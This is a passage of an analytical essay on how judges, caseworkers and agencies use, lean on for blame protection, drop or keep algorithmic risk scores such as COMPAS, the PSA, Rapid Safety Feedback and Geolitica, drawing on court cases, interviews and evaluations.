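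How caseworkers use scores also depends on their seniority and workplace. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cheng and Chouldechova, 2022) found that senior workers on a child-abuse hotline were far more likely than junior ones to send a report for investigation, even when the score was the same. UConn Today's *Too Hot or Too Cold?* describes research in a state with tight rules on using the tool, where some workers manipulated it and others escalated cases they would not themselves have judged risky. Those escalations are the closest these studies come to showing the deference that critics feared, but they seem to have resulted more from the agency's rules than from faith in the score.

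Effects across whole systems look small. In *Risk Scoring and Welfare State Contact*, Eiermann (2024) used data from 121 counties in eight states and found that adopting risk-scoring tools reduced confirmed maltreatment among investigated children by around 1%. Confirmed maltreatment is a less direct measure of harm than hospital admissions, since it could fall if fewer children suffered harm or if investigators confirmed fewer cases.

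### What laboratory studies add

In the laboratory, researchers can give every participant the same cases and check the predictions against known outcomes. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi summarise two such experiments from 2019, both with algorithmic advice about reoffending. In one, participants changed their predictions in only 7% of cases after seeing the advice. In the other, participants who saw the advice predicted more accurately than those who didn't, but significantly less accurately than the algorithm alone. The advice also affected predictions for black and white defendants differently when the risk was high.

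These participants were lay people with only a small payment at stake, so their behaviour is weak evidence about judges. But as in the court studies, they took some account of the advice and relied mostly on their own view. The students in the flight simulator behaved very differently, perhaps partly because their aid was more reliable. It was right so often that checking it seemed a waste of effort, whereas anyone who uses a court risk tool for long will see it fail.

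An experiment with professional recruiters supports this explanation. Dell'Acqua, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, found that recruiters who worked with low-quality AI learned to work with it better and improved their own performance, and that experienced recruiters accounted for most of the effect. He concludes that people and AI together may sometimes perform best with a worse AI, because a very good one gives people little reason to stay alert. If so, judges may have resisted automation bias partly because their tools were mediocre, and they might check a much more accurate tool less carefully.

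## Whether scores protect officials from liability and blame, 2016–2026

A judge who learns nothing from a risk score may still want one in the case file. If a released defendant kills someone, the judge can cite the low score as evidence that the decision was reasonable. *Liability shielding* means using a tool to reduce one's risk of lawsuits, discipline or blame. It could explain why institutions keep tools that predict no better than a two-factor rule, because even an inaccurate score can protect officials if other people respect it.

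American judges have little need for a score to protect them from lawsuits, because they are immune from damages for their judicial acts, even malicious ones, unless they clearly had no jurisdiction. In *Stump v. Sparkman* (1978), the US Supreme Court applied this immunity to an Indiana judge who had approved the sterilisation of a 15-year-old girl without a hearing and without her knowledge. Doctors, private hospitals and companies have no such immunity, so lawsuits may be their main worry.

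Judges can still lose their posts in Virginia, where the legislature reappoints them every eight years. Stevenson and Doleac explain that since 2009 the evaluation has formally included compliance with the sentencing guidelines. A judge who departs from the guidelines must also give a written reason. But if a drug or property offender has a low enough risk score, an alternative to prison counts as compliant. A low score therefore lets the judge be lenient without having to justify the sentence in writing or hurting their compliance record. This protection comes from the state's rules, so it would be just as strong if the score had no predictive value.

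The third danger is public blame, which is probably the largest for most judges. Voters, newspapers and victims' families can blame a judge for any decision, even if the judge is immune from damages.

### What *Loomis* allowed

Prosecutors in La Crosse, Wisconsin, said that Eric Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. Loomis denied it, but pleaded guilty to fleeing an officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. His sentencing report included COMPAS scores, which rated him high on all three risks they measured. It also warned that the scores were not intended to determine whether an offender goes to prison or for how long. The prosecutor cited them as a factor in the sentence anyway. The judge ruled out probation, citing the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history and the risk scores. The sentences for the two offenses totaled six years in prison and five under supervision.

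In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), Loomis argued that he couldn't check the score's accuracy because its formula was secret, that the score described a group instead of him, and that it unfairly took account of his sex. The Wisconsin Supreme Court justices rejected all three arguments. They noted that Loomis could check the 21 questions and answers listed in his report, although he couldn't learn how the company weighted them. They thought that group data could help a judge who also considered the individual, and that using sex made the predictions more accurate. They also set out how judges may use the scores.

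| A judge may use a COMPAS score to help | A judge may not use it |
|---|---|
| divert low-risk offenders from prison | to determine whether someone goes to prison |
| assess whether an offender can live safely under supervision in the community | as the deciding factor in that assessment |
| set the conditions of probation and supervision, and respond to violations | to determine how severe a sentence is |

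Judges must also explain which other factors independently support the sentence, and any sentencing report with a COMPAS score must carry these warnings:

- The company has refused to disclose how it weights the factors or calculates the scores.
- The scores can identify groups of high-risk offenders, but not a particular high-risk individual.
- Some studies have asked whether the scores disproportionately rate minority offenders as high-risk.
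- The tool compares defendants with a national sample, nobody has validated it for Wisconsin, and such tools need constant monitoring as populations change.
- The developer intended COMPAS for decisions about treatment, supervision and parole, not for sentencing.

These limits are hard to apply. A judge who concludes that an offender can't live safely in the community has usually more or less decided on prison. Read strictly, the rules allow a low score to support leniency but not a high score to determine that someone goes to prison. Yet Loomis's judge cited his high scores when ruling out probation, then said at a later hearing that the sentence would have been "exactly the same" without them. The justices accepted this, found that the judge had given the scores little or no weight, and let the sentence stand.

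The ruling gives judges little legal protection, because they cannot defend a sentence by saying that the score decided it. It also does little for defendants, since a judge can mention a high score in court and, if the defendant appeals, say that the other facts were enough. Chief Justice Patience Roggensack wrote separately to stress that judges may "consider" COMPAS but not "rely" on it. That distinction is hard to enforce, because a score that agrees with the judge makes a sentence look better supported without changing it.

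Justice Shirley Abrahamson wanted judges to discuss a tool's strengths and weaknesses on the record. She complained that the lawyers on both sides had few answers when the court asked how COMPAS worked, yet her colleagues had refused to let Northpointe file a brief. In a footnote, she cited a study by Sheldon Zhang and colleagues in which a model using only four facts (sex, age, age at first arrest and number of past arrests) did as well as COMPAS. Two years before Dressel and Farid published their findings, the court therefore had evidence that a simple baseline could match COMPAS. The majority discussed other studies of COMPAS but said that the court was in no position to judge the science.

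The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017. The vendor, equivant, headlined its account, *Wisconsin vs. Loomis*, with the claim that the state supreme court had affirmed the use of COMPAS in sentencing. An agency can cite the ruling in much the same way. The ruling lets it keep using the tool as long as it attaches the warnings, without first showing that the tool beats a cheaper alternative.

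### A killing in New Jersey

In April 2017, New Jersey police arrested Jules Black for possessing a gun despite a felony conviction. The courts released Black the next day without requiring bail. June Rodgers alleged that Black murdered her 26-year-old son, Christian, three days later. She blamed a low PSA score for the release and sued the Arnold foundation under New Jersey's product liability law, which can make a manufacturer pay for harm caused by a defective product without proof of carelessness. She argued that the PSA was defective because it left out gun possession and sex crimes as signs of risk.

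In June 2019, Judge Joseph Rodriguez of the U.S. District Court for the District of New Jersey dismissed *June Rodgers v. Laura and John Arnold Foundation*. He held that the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) was not a product, because it was neither a physical object nor anything similar, and the foundation did not distribute it commercially. He also treated it as information and guidance, which the First Amendment protects as speech. He added that even a defective product would have to be the legal cause of the death at issue, and that in every case a judge's discretion to detain or release "creates an obstacle" to proving this. New Jersey judges must consider many factors besides the PSA and are free to reject its recommendation.

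The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit decided the appeal in *June Rodgers v. Christopher Christie* (2020). The three judges agreed that the PSA was not a product and did not decide the question of causation. They marked their opinion non-precedential, so later courts don't have to follow it.

The case offers other toolmakers only limited protection. The foundation benefited from distributing the PSA for free, whereas equivant sells COMPAS. Courts and legislators have also become more willing to treat software as a product. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims to proceed against Character.AI, which makes a chatbot app. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive explicitly covers software and applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026.

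Rodriguez's point about causation may matter more in the long run, because it gives toolmakers a reason to keep their tools advisory. If a judge's free choice breaks the causal link between a score and a killing, toolmakers are safer from liability when judges can override the score than when they must obey it. Arnold Ventures' *Federal Lawsuit Challenging New Jersey Bail Reform Dismissed* (2019) quotes the ruling's statement that the PSA "merely informs" a judge's decision. The justices in *Loomis* likewise approved of COMPAS partly because judges could disagree with its score.

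Both courts thus made the judge responsible for the decision, and the judge is immune from damages. A defendant jailed because of a bad score, or a family harmed by someone released because of one, may be unable to recover damages from anyone. Public blame is the remaining way to hold anyone to account.

### What judges say about their cover

Between July 2022 and July 2023, Esthappan interviewed 27 judges in four large US courts, one each in the Northwest, Midwest, South and West. They were 44% of the judges handling bail hearings in those courts, an unusually high share for a group that rarely talks to researchers. Esthappan also interviewed lawyers and court staff, and watched 50 hours of hearings in the Midwestern court.

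Judges often doubted the scores, but some relied on them to get through their caseload when they had little time to look at anything else. One, whom Esthappan calls Judge Brown, said he usually looked for the reasons behind a high score, but when he was in a hurry he went straight to the number and used it to guess whether the prosecutor would ask for detention.

Judges set the scores aside when they trusted their own judgment more. Judge Garcia described a 62-year-old charged with possessing a tenth of a gram of crack cocaine, whose long criminal record had produced a high score. She rejected the recommendation of strict conditions. Months later, Esthappan watched her interrupt a public defender who was citing a client's low score. The client was charged with battery using a gun with an extra-large magazine, and Garcia ordered detention. Both decisions are defensible, since the tool gave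 too much weight to old offences in the first case and ignored the weapon in the second.

The judges also talked about blame. Those in the Southern county, who have to win re-election, had a "rule," named after the local newspaper, against making any decision that might put them in it the next day. Judge Hall described using the score when a victim wanted someone locked up: "If I'm being honest, sometimes we'll use it as a justification." He would tell the court that the score predicted success on release and that the law required him to set bond accordingly. Many judges opened hearings by saying that a statistically validated tool guided their decisions. When a score was inconvenient, they introduced it with "despite" and gave another reason for the decision.

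Esthappan concludes that judges used the scores selectively to justify punitive decisions. The interviews support the claim that judges used the scores selectively better than the claim that they did so to be punitive. Judge Hall, the clearest example of a judge using a score to deflect blame, was defending a lenient decision that went against a victim's wishes. The study relies mainly on judges' own accounts and did not measure how the scores affected outcomes, so it can't show whether judges used them more often to defend punitive or lenient decisions.

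Judges said they could suffer politically for releasing someone a tool recommended detaining, but not for being harsher than it recommended. If that fear were strong, judges would seldom release people whom a tool recommends detaining. But in the mid-Atlantic city that Angelova and colleagues studied, judges rejected more than half of such recommendations, so the fear can't have been decisive there.

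Judges may also cite a score for reasons other than avoiding blame. DeMichele, Comfort and colleagues interviewed judges who used the PSA and suggest in *The Intuitive-Override Model* that a score can prompt judges to question a hunch, but they did not test whether it does. In court, a judge who had checked a hunch against the score would cite it in the same words as a judge seeking protection from blame.

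### Shorter sentences for rape in Virginia

The best evidence that scores protect judges comes from a Virginia policy meant to lengthen sentences. In July 2001, a year before its statewide tool for nonviolent offenders, the state introduced a separate risk tool for people convicted of rape or sexual assault. If an offender's score passed the first, second or third cut-off, the top of the recommended sentencing range rose by 50%, 100% or 300%, and the tool never recommended shorter sentences.

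Stevenson and Doleac found that judges responded to the cut-offs. Offenders just above the first cut-off received sentences about 34% longer than those just below it. But they also found, using unscored offenders to allow for other trends, that sentences for rape fell by about 24% overall after the change. The chance of going to jail or prison also fell, by five percentage points. Judges must have reduced sentences for lower-scoring offenders by more than they increased them for the rest.

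Several judges had told the researchers that judges face worse consequences for releasing someone who reoffends than for jailing someone who wouldn't have. A low risk score could act as a second opinion and make leniency safer for the judge. Stevenson and Doleac named this the "Willie Horton hypothesis", after a prisoner who committed violent crimes while on release from a Massachusetts prison and then featured in attack adverts during the 1988 presidential election. They also mention Aaron Persky, a California judge whom voters recalled after he gave a Stanford student six months in jail for sexual assault. They write that a low risk score might not have saved his job, but would almost certainly have featured in his defence.

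A score could change sentences by shifting blame, even if it contains no new information. Suppose a judge gives a weight of 1 to a needless prison sentence and a weight of 9 to the blame for a lenient sentence followed by a new crime. If the chance of a new crime is p, the judge is lenient when 9p is less than 1 − p, which means when the risk is below 10%. If a low score halves the blame, this threshold rises to 1/5.5, or about 18%. If a high score doubles the blame, it falls to 1/19, or about 5%. Some low-scoring offenders then receive shorter sentences and some high-scoring ones receive longer sentences, although the judge's estimate of each offender's risk has not changed. The overall effect depends on how many offenders fall in each group and how much the blame shifts.

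A rival explanation is the way the new policy changed the recommended sentencing ranges. Stevenson and Doleac (2023), in *The Counterintuitive Consequences of Sex Offender Risk Assessments at Sentencing*, report that sentences for sexual assault rose while those for rape fell. For sexual assault, the policy raised both the bottom and the top of the range. For rape, it raised only the top, so judges could still give a short sentence without departing from the guidelines. This explains the difference between the two crimes well, but not why judges became more lenient towards rape than before, since the bottom of that range had not moved.

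Judges may have concluded from the tool that sex offenders were less dangerous than they had thought. Stevenson and Doleac doubt this because the tool only ranked offenders against one another and gave no probability of reoffending. But the worksheet had a box for each increase in the sentencing range, and judges may have read three empty boxes as advice to be lenient. Stevenson and Doleac also found that judges responded to missing recommendations as well as to those given. Protection from blame is a plausible explanation for the fall in sentences, and some judges endorsed it, but the sentencing data can't distinguish it from judges misreading the form.

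The reduction in imprisonment did not extend to Virginia's nonviolent offenders, as it should have if scores gave strong protection in general. This may be because leniency towards a shoplifter causes less outrage, so judges need less protection from blame. The American Constitution Society's *ACS Releases Roadblock to Reform* (2018) announces a report in which the same two researchers blamed the disappointing results in Kentucky and Virginia on political pressure on judges to look tough on crime. Any protection the scores gave was too weak to overcome that pressure.

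### Managers, mock jurors and the public

Officials make some decisions to protect themselves. For a 2019 article, Florian Artinger, Sabrina Artinger and Gerd Gigerenzer surveyed 950 managers in a public administration. They called a decision *defensive* if the manager passed over the best option for the organisation and chose one that offered the manager more protection if things went wrong. On average, managers classed about a quarter of their ten most important decisions of the past year as defensive, and about 80% reported at least one.

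An official who bought a well-known risk tool while believing that a two-factor rule would work as well would be making a defensive decision in this sense. After a scandal, a nationally validated instrument would probably be easier to defend than a simple score based on age and missed court dates. The survey did not cover algorithms, though, so it shows that the motive is common but not that this motive keeps risk tools in use.

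A tool protects its user only if other people judge the user more leniently because of it. Michael Bernstein and colleagues tested this with mock jurors in a 2025 *NEJM AI* study. More than 1,300 American adults read about a patient suing a radiologist for missing either a brain bleed or lung cancer. In some versions, the radiologist had used no AI. In others, an AI system had also missed the problem, or had detected it and the radiologist had disagreed. The table gives the share of participants who sided with the patient.

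| | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 56% | 65% |
| AI also missed it | 50% | 64% |
| AI caught it, radiologist disagreed | 73% | 79% |

Overriding a correct AI clearly made the radiologist look worse. Agreeing with a mistaken AI gave little protection, since neither figure in the second row differed significantly from the corresponding figure in the first row. For the brain bleed, when jurors learned how often the AI's positive findings were false alarms, they were more forgiving of a radiologist who had disagreed with it. A hospital might therefore protect its doctors better by keeping records of the AI's errors.

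An earlier experiment did find that following advice protected some doctors from blame. In 2021, Kevin Tobia, Aileen Nielsen and Alexander Stremitzer asked about 2,000 American adults to judge a doctor whose choice of drug dose had harmed a patient. When an AI had recommended the standard dose, participants were more lenient towards doctors who accepted the advice than towards those who rejected it. When the AI had recommended an unusual dose, participants were not similarly lenient towards doctors who rejected it and gave the standard dose. Both standard medical practice and the AI's advice affected their judgments, and they were most lenient towards doctors who followed both.

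Results for judges are weaker. Adam Ozer, Philip Waggoner and Ryan Kennedy (2024) ran two survey experiments on representative American samples, in which a judge either agreed or disagreed with an algorithm's advice. Neither agreeing nor disagreeing had the expected effect on how much people blamed the judge overall, and advice from an algorithm made no more difference than advice from other sources. Gabriel Lima, Nina Grgić-Hlača and Meeyoung Cha (2021) ran experiments on bail decisions, in which participants blamed AI systems and humans similarly for the same task and expected both to justify their decisions.

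The claim that a score protects officials who follow it and exposes those who override it therefore holds only in part. For doctors, it is better established that overriding the advice exposes them than that following it protects them. For judges, experiments on the public have not reliably shown either effect. The kind of advice may explain some of the difference. When an AI marks a bleed on a scan that the radiologist missed, everyone can later see that the AI was right. A defendant's later behavior can't prove a 30% risk score right or wrong, so the score is less useful to someone accusing the judge of a mistake.

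Judges may still act as if scores protect them from blame. They have seen colleagues face public anger over a release, and few are likely to have read experiments on how the public assigns blame. Institutions could therefore keep using a tool because officials believe it protects them, even if most voters pay no attention to it.

### When the human takes the blame for the system

In a 2019 article, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish used the term *moral crumple zone* for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, and so shields the system and its makers. The term refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Her examples include the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where misleading instruments contributed to the operators' mistakes, and the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447, whose pilots suddenly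 had to take over when the autopilot switched off. In both cases, much of the blame fell on people who had only limited control of a complicated machine.

In 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. Prosecutors decided they had no basis for charging the company, but they charged the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, who had been looking at a phone. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

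*Loomis* and Rodgers's case formally resemble Elish's cases, because the courts in both treated the judge's freedom to disagree with the score as a safeguard, and the court in the New Jersey case also counted it in the toolmaker's favour. But a judge has much more control than Elish's operators did. A judge doesn't have to take over from a risk score in an emergency, and can reject one without giving the company a reason. Blaming the judge for a bad release is therefore less unfair than blaming a pilot for a confusing cockpit, although a judge who has four minutes per hearing and can't see the formula would find it hard to spot a wrong score.

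The idea fits doctors better. A radiologist reading scans under time pressure may be unable to tell which of an AI's many alerts is correct, and has no immunity from lawsuits. In Bernstein's experiment, the radiologist attracted more blame for dismissing a correct alert. The radiologist may also have had no say in buying the system. The managers who chose it can defend their decision by pointing to its validation studies and to the trained professional who has the final word. A hospital can therefore have a defensive reason to keep a tool even if it makes its doctors easier to sue.

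## Why some tools are dropped and others kept, 2017–2026

Public agencies sometimes give up an algorithm, and their reasons help test the explanations for why others keep theirs. An agency that cared mainly about prediction would drop a tool on learning that it predicted badly, while one that cared mainly about appearances could keep it through years of poor results and drop it only when it embarrassed someone.

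*Automating Public Services* (Redden, Brand and colleagues, 2022) covers 61 automated systems that public bodies in Australia, Canada, Europe, New Zealand and the United States had paused, cancelled or banned. In 2020 the researchers, from the Data Justice Lab, asked experts in each country for examples and searched news reports, government documents and websites for more. They then counted the factors behind each decision, often recording several for one system.

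| Factor in the decision | Systems (of 61) |
|---|---|
| Officials doubted that the system was effective | 31 |
| Criticism or protest by civil society groups | 26 |
| Critical media investigation | 24 |
| Legal action | 19 |
| Officials' concern about privacy, fairness or bias | 13 |
| Critical government review | 12 |
| Political intervention | 8 |
| Problems with purchasing or ownership | 6 |
| Other | 5 |
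| A company withdrew the system | 3 |

Doubts about effectiveness are the most common reason on the list, but the category includes everything from a measured failure to a director's impression, which limits how far this supports the view that agencies respond to evidence. Legal action is also a broad category. Nine of its 19 cases were bans passed by city councils, so at most ten were lawsuits or formal complaints. The list has no separate category for cost, which played a part in several cases, or for losing to a cheaper method.

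A larger problem is that the sample contains no systems that survived. Nobody knows how many systems performed poorly, so the count can't show how often bad results lead to cancellation. If public bodies in these countries ran 1,000 poor performers and cancelled 31 of them for that reason, the cancellation rate would be only about 3%. Searching the news also tends to find cases that attracted reporters and protesters. And many of the 61 decisions did not concern risk tools, including 17 about facial recognition.

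Agencies cancelled 31 systems that were already in use and only nine after a pilot. They seldom cancelled one in use without outside pressure. Of those 31 cancellations, 17 followed critical press coverage and 18 followed a government review or a legal challenge.

### Illinois's alerts about children

In 2015 the Illinois Department of Children and Family Services adopted Rapid Safety Feedback, a tool from the Florida charity Eckerd Connects and its commercial partner, Mindshare Technology. Every night the software drew on the state's case files and gave each child reported to the abuse hotline a score from 1 to 100. The score was meant to reflect the child's risk of being killed or severely injured within two years.

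Miller (2017), in *DCFS says it's scrapping predictive analytics program*, quotes the *Chicago Tribune*'s findings from the department's records. The software gave more than 4,100 children a 90% or higher probability of death or injury, and gave 369 children, all under nine, a probability of 100%. The alerts overwhelmed caseworkers. Yet the software had given no high score to Semaj Crosby, a 17-month-old who was found dead after at least ten abuse investigations.

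Taken literally, the scores meant that at least 3,690 of those 4,100 children would be killed or badly hurt within two years. Eckerd Connects replied that a score showed how closely a case resembled past tragedies and was never a forecast of death, and that it had corrected the confusing wording. It added that 4,100 was less than 3% of the 150,000 or more cases it had analysed. That is a reasonable defence of the ranking, because a badly calibrated tool can still have a good AUC. A department could sensibly take a second look at the top 3% of its cases even if the percentages attached to them were absurd.

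A few missed deaths can't show how well the tool ranked children, and neither side publicly reported an AUC or a comparison with a simple baseline. One obvious baseline was to rank children by the number of earlier investigations. Semaj Crosby had ten or more, so she would probably have ranked near the top.

The department's director, Beverly Walker, ended the $366,000 programme in December 2017 because it "didn't seem to be predicting much", the Associated Press (2017) reported. Walker also had little reason to defend the tool, which the previous director had brought in before leaving during an ethics inquiry. Inspectors had found that the department wrongly classified the contract as a grant, which let it avoid the state's bidding rules. Eckerd Connects blamed errors in the department's data. Redden and colleagues add that the case files did not link investigations of a child to those of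 the child's siblings. After dropping the tool, the department began improving those links, which would help caseworkers whatever method they used.

### Police predictions in Los Angeles and New Jersey

The Los Angeles police used two systems. PredPol, which its maker later renamed Geolitica, marked 500-by-500-foot boxes on a map where it predicted a crime in the next 12 hours. Operation LASER included a score for individuals, with 5 points for gang membership, 5 for being on parole or probation, 5 for each recent gun incident or arrest for violence, and 1 for each "quality" contact with the police. Officers concentrated on the people with the highest scores, so being stopped raised a person's score and gave officers a reason to stop that person again.

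Activists who had campaigned against LASER and PredPol for years demanded an audit in 2018. The Los Angeles Police Commission Office of the Inspector General responded with its *Review of Selected Los Angeles Police Department Data-Driven Policing Strategies* (2019). According to Redden and colleagues, the auditors found that officers used LASER so inconsistently that nobody could tell whether it worked. MuckRock reported in *Eight years in, LAPD can’t measure PredPol’s effect on crime* that the department also could not measure PredPol's effect after eight years.

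The Los Angeles police announced the end of LASER in April 2019 and stopped using PredPol a year later. The police chief said they dropped PredPol because of the pandemic's effect on the budget, while activists credited their own campaign. Neither explanation depends on how well PredPol predicted crime, which the department still didn't know.

Journalists at The Markup later tested the software in another city (*How we assessed the accuracy of predictive policing software*, 2023). They found Geolitica's predictions on an unsecured server and asked 38 police departments for patrol records, because a patrol might prevent a predicted crime and make a good prediction look wrong. Only Plainfield, New Jersey, supplied enough data. The journalists checked 23,631 predictions from 2018 for places that officers had not visited. Most of these predictions concerned two groups of crimes.

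| | Robbery and aggravated assault | Burglary |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions | 5,722 | 10,141 |
| Crimes reported | 139 | 116 |
| Crimes that matched a prediction | 20 | 8 |
| Share of predictions that were right | 0.6% | 0.1% |

The journalists judged the software only slightly better than throwing darts at a map. A rough calculation suggests that this is too harsh on the robbery and assault predictions. Plainfield covers about six square miles, or around 465 boxes of the size used in the test. The 139 crimes took place over 297 days, an average of 0.22 per police shift of just over 11 hours. A box picked at random for one shift would therefore match one of these crimes about once in 2,100 tries. Geolitica's predictions were right about once in 180, or nearly 12 times as often. Its burglary predictions were right only two or three times as often as random picks.

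Random guessing is an easy baseline to beat, though, because crime clusters. The Markup cites a study of Seattle in which half of all reported incidents happened on 4.5% of the blocks. Guesses limited to those blocks would be right about 11 times as often as random ones. If Plainfield's crime were equally concentrated, a map of past crimes would have predicted robbery and assault about as well as the software did, and burglary much better. This comparison favors the map, since it picks Seattle's worst blocks after the crimes happened and counts every kind of crime. Plainfield's police could have made a fairer comparison from their own records before they signed the contract.

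The police department gave up its predictive policing software because officers seem to have rarely used it. "I don't believe we really used it that often, if at all," Captain David Guarino says in The Markup's *Predictive Policing Software Terrible At Predicting Crimes* (2023). Officers had visited 129 of 23,760 predicted locations, apparently by coincidence. The department had agreed to pay $20,500 for the first year and $15,500 for an extension, and Guarino thought the money might have been better spent on a summer mentoring programme.

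### A Dutch court and two pilots

The Dutch government's System Risk Indication (SyRI) combined personal data, including work, property, pension and debt records, to find addresses with a raised risk of benefit or tax fraud. Parliament gave it a legal basis in 2014. Civil rights groups, a trade union and two well-known authors sued, and in February 2020 a court in The Hague ruled that the law behind SyRI violated the right to private life in the European Convention on Human Rights. The judges said the law had to strike a fair balance between fighting fraud and protecting privacy, and they criticised how little anyone could find out about the system.

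That objection would also apply to an accurate system. Poor performance came up only afterwards, when the responsible minister, Tamara van Ark, decided not to appeal because SyRI was neither efficient nor effective. Redden and colleagues cite media reports that it had found only fraud cases officials already knew about. If so, the government had kept an ineffective tool for years and admitted it once a court had made it difficult to continue.

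Amsterdam took more care with Smart Check, a model meant to pick out welfare applications that needed investigation. Reporters from Lighthouse Reports, *MIT Technology Review* and the newspaper *Trouw* reconstructed its history in 2025. The first version wrongly flagged too many migrants, so the developers reweighted the training data to correct this. In a live pilot in 2023, the model was instead biased against Dutch nationals and women. It was also no better than the city's caseworkers at finding applications that needed investigation, and the city dropped it.

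The interior minister of the German state of Baden-Württemberg also ended a project using PRECOBS, a program that predicts burglaries, in 2019. The police had struggled to find independent evaluations of such software, so they asked outside researchers to review two pilots. The program seemed moderately effective in towns and ineffective in the countryside, and officers were about evenly split over it. Both the reviewers and the police concluded that the money would do more good elsewhere.

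Of the cases here, Amsterdam and Baden-Württemberg most clearly dropped a tool because of evidence about its performance. Both governments decided in advance to measure the results, and did so while few people depended on the software. They also had less to explain than Illinois did, because a failed pilot looks prudent rather than wasteful, unlike aệ failed system in full use.

### A sentencing tool that judges ignored

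A tool can also remain in place when almost nobody uses it, as in Pennsylvania. The legislature ordered a risk tool for sentencing in 2010, and the state's sentencing commission spent nearly ten years developing one. Courts officially began using it in 2020. For *Ghosting the Machine*, Dasha Pruss interviewed 23 judges and other court officials, who called the tool "useless", "boring" and "a non-thing". Some didn't know that their courts were supposed to consult it, and one asked how the recommendation was meant to arrive.

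Critics had partly brought this about by persuading the commission, during years of public hearings, not to show judges the risk scores. The final version only suggests that a judge order more information about low-risk and high-risk defendants, usually a presentence report from a probation officer. The report can take 60 days, which the defendant may spend in jail. In some counties it contains little that a judge couldn't learn by asking the defendant, and in others it already includes a score from a different tool.

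Pruss found that these practical problems mattered more than distrust of algorithms. Most of the judges wanted more data at sentencing, and over half wanted more meaningful information, such as which programmes work best for people whose crimes involve drugs. Even judges who described themselves as cheerleaders for risk tools dismissed this one. The commission's own early analysis found that the tool had no effect. The tool still satisfied the legislature's order, and Pruss argues that it gave the false impression that the state was doing something about mass incarceration.

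This is a strong case of decoupling, and it shows why being ignored can help a tool stay in use. Judges who ignored it had little reason to campaign against it, and a tool with no effect on sentences is unlikely to cause a scandal.

### What keeps a tool in place

Tools required by law are the least likely to be dropped. Pennsylvania's commission could not simply stop offering a risk tool, because the legislature had ordered one. Keeping an ineffective tool is easier than repealing the mandate, which takes political effort and may require a legislator to explain why courts should have less information about dangerous people.

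An agency may also keep a tool because it comes with something else the agency wants. Hospitals that already run Epic's records software save little by switching off its risk scores. Geolitica sold police departments a platform that mapped where officers had patrolled. It offered San Ramon, California, three levels of service, and the city bought the cheapest, which did not include automatic guidance on where to patrol. Only the most expensive did. When Geolitica announced that it would close at the end of 2023, SoundThinking began moving its customers to a similar platform but said it had not bought the crime prediction code. In The Markup's account, the rest of the bundle therefore lasted longer than the predictions. In most bundles nobody separates the two, and an agency that values the maps keeps paying for the forecasts too.

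Outsiders can test a tool more easily without its formula than without its scores and outcomes. Dressel and Farid compared COMPAS with a two-factor rule without seeing COMPAS's formula, and The Markup tested Geolitica without its code. Both tests needed only predictions and a record of what happened next. But ProPublica had to obtain the COMPAS scores from a sheriff's office, and The Markup came across Geolitica's predictions on an unprotected server.

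Training probably matters too, although the evidence is limited. An agency can't recover the money it has spent teaching staff to use a tool, so that money shouldn't affect whether it keeps the tool. The cost of training staff to use a replacement is a valid reason to wait, but it is small if the replacement has only two factors.

The most general reason these tools stay in use is that testing them against a simple baseline is usually nobody's job. A court analyst with past scores, ages, criminal records and outcomes could compare a tool's AUC with that of a two-factor rule in a few days once the records were in order. The vendor, however, gains nothing from showing that its tool only matches the rule, and the manager who bought it could lose credit for the purchase. Researchers would gladly do the comparison, but they have to persuade the agency to share its records. In Los Angeles, activists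 had to insist before the question reached an official with the power to demand those records.

### Justice tools without public evaluations

Sargeant (2026) mapped 45 AI tools used or under development in the UK justice system, mostly in civil, family and administrative settings. The review, *Artificial intelligence & justice*, was written for the Nuffield Foundation, a charity that funds social research. Seven of the tools had a public evaluation, one was still being evaluated, and 37 had none. Of the 27 tools already in live use, 22 had no public evaluation.

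The government evaluated its own tools in three of the seven cases, academics did the evaluation in another three, and a vendor commissioned the last. Sargeant counted only public evaluations, so some agencies may have tested other tools privately.

Few of these tools assess risk. At least 28 of the 45 use large language models, typically for tasks such as transcribing hearings, summarising documents and answering legal questions. The figures are therefore weak evidence about scores such as COMPAS and the PSA, which researchers have studied for years, but they suggest that public bodies are repeating an old habit with new software. The type of model is disclosed for 13 of the 45 tools, so an outsider often can't tell whether two agencies have bought nearly the same tool.

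Some developers run good tests but publish little about them. Citizens Advice, a charity that gives free legal and financial advice, helped develop Caddy, an assistant that drafts answers for its advisers. The developers ran a randomised trial, sending some questions to Caddy and others to a human supervisor as before. They released only selected findings, in a blog post that gave no sample size and described the experience of advisers but not of the people who had come for help. Caddy has since spread to six local offices, with a national expansion planned for 2026.

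Existing evaluations mostly measure time saved and staff satisfaction. Sargeant found no UK study that measured whether a tool had changed the outcome of anyone's legal problem. A randomised trial of a housing advice chatbot in London, due to report in 2027, may come closer to measuring this. Even if the chatbot proves better than no help, a well-written leaflet might work just as well.

### What a tool offers besides prediction

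Defenders of risk tools can accept most of this and still argue against dropping a tool just because it performs no better than a simple rule. A score can make decisions more consistent, give people a written reason, save time and let policymakers guide thousands of decisions at once.

Consistency is the best supported of these benefits. In Harris County, two magistrates handling similar cases agreed only about 55% of the time. Suppose each magistrate followed a common rule in 70% of cases, chosen independently, and otherwise decided as before. Both would follow the rule, and so agree, in 49% of cases. If they agreed 55% of the time in the rest, overall agreement would rise to about 77%, whether or not the rule predicted anything. The PSA printout seems to have had a similar effect in Dane County.

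A written score also gives defendants something to dispute. A federal prisoner appealing a parole decision, for example, could point out that the examiner had counted a conviction twice. A score can also save time, which matters in a hurried bail court and even more in child protection, where a family's file may go back years and a score can spare staff some of the search.

Governments in particular benefit from being able to set policy through a tool. The cut-off in Virginia's tool let the state specify which nonviolent offenders it wanted to keep out of prison. It could not have done this by asking every judge to be somewhat more lenient.

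Police in Baden-Württemberg found another use for their burglary software. The staff who ran it said it helped them convince colleagues to patrol a particular neighbourhood, though they may have known where to send patrols without it.

### Would one sheet of paper do?

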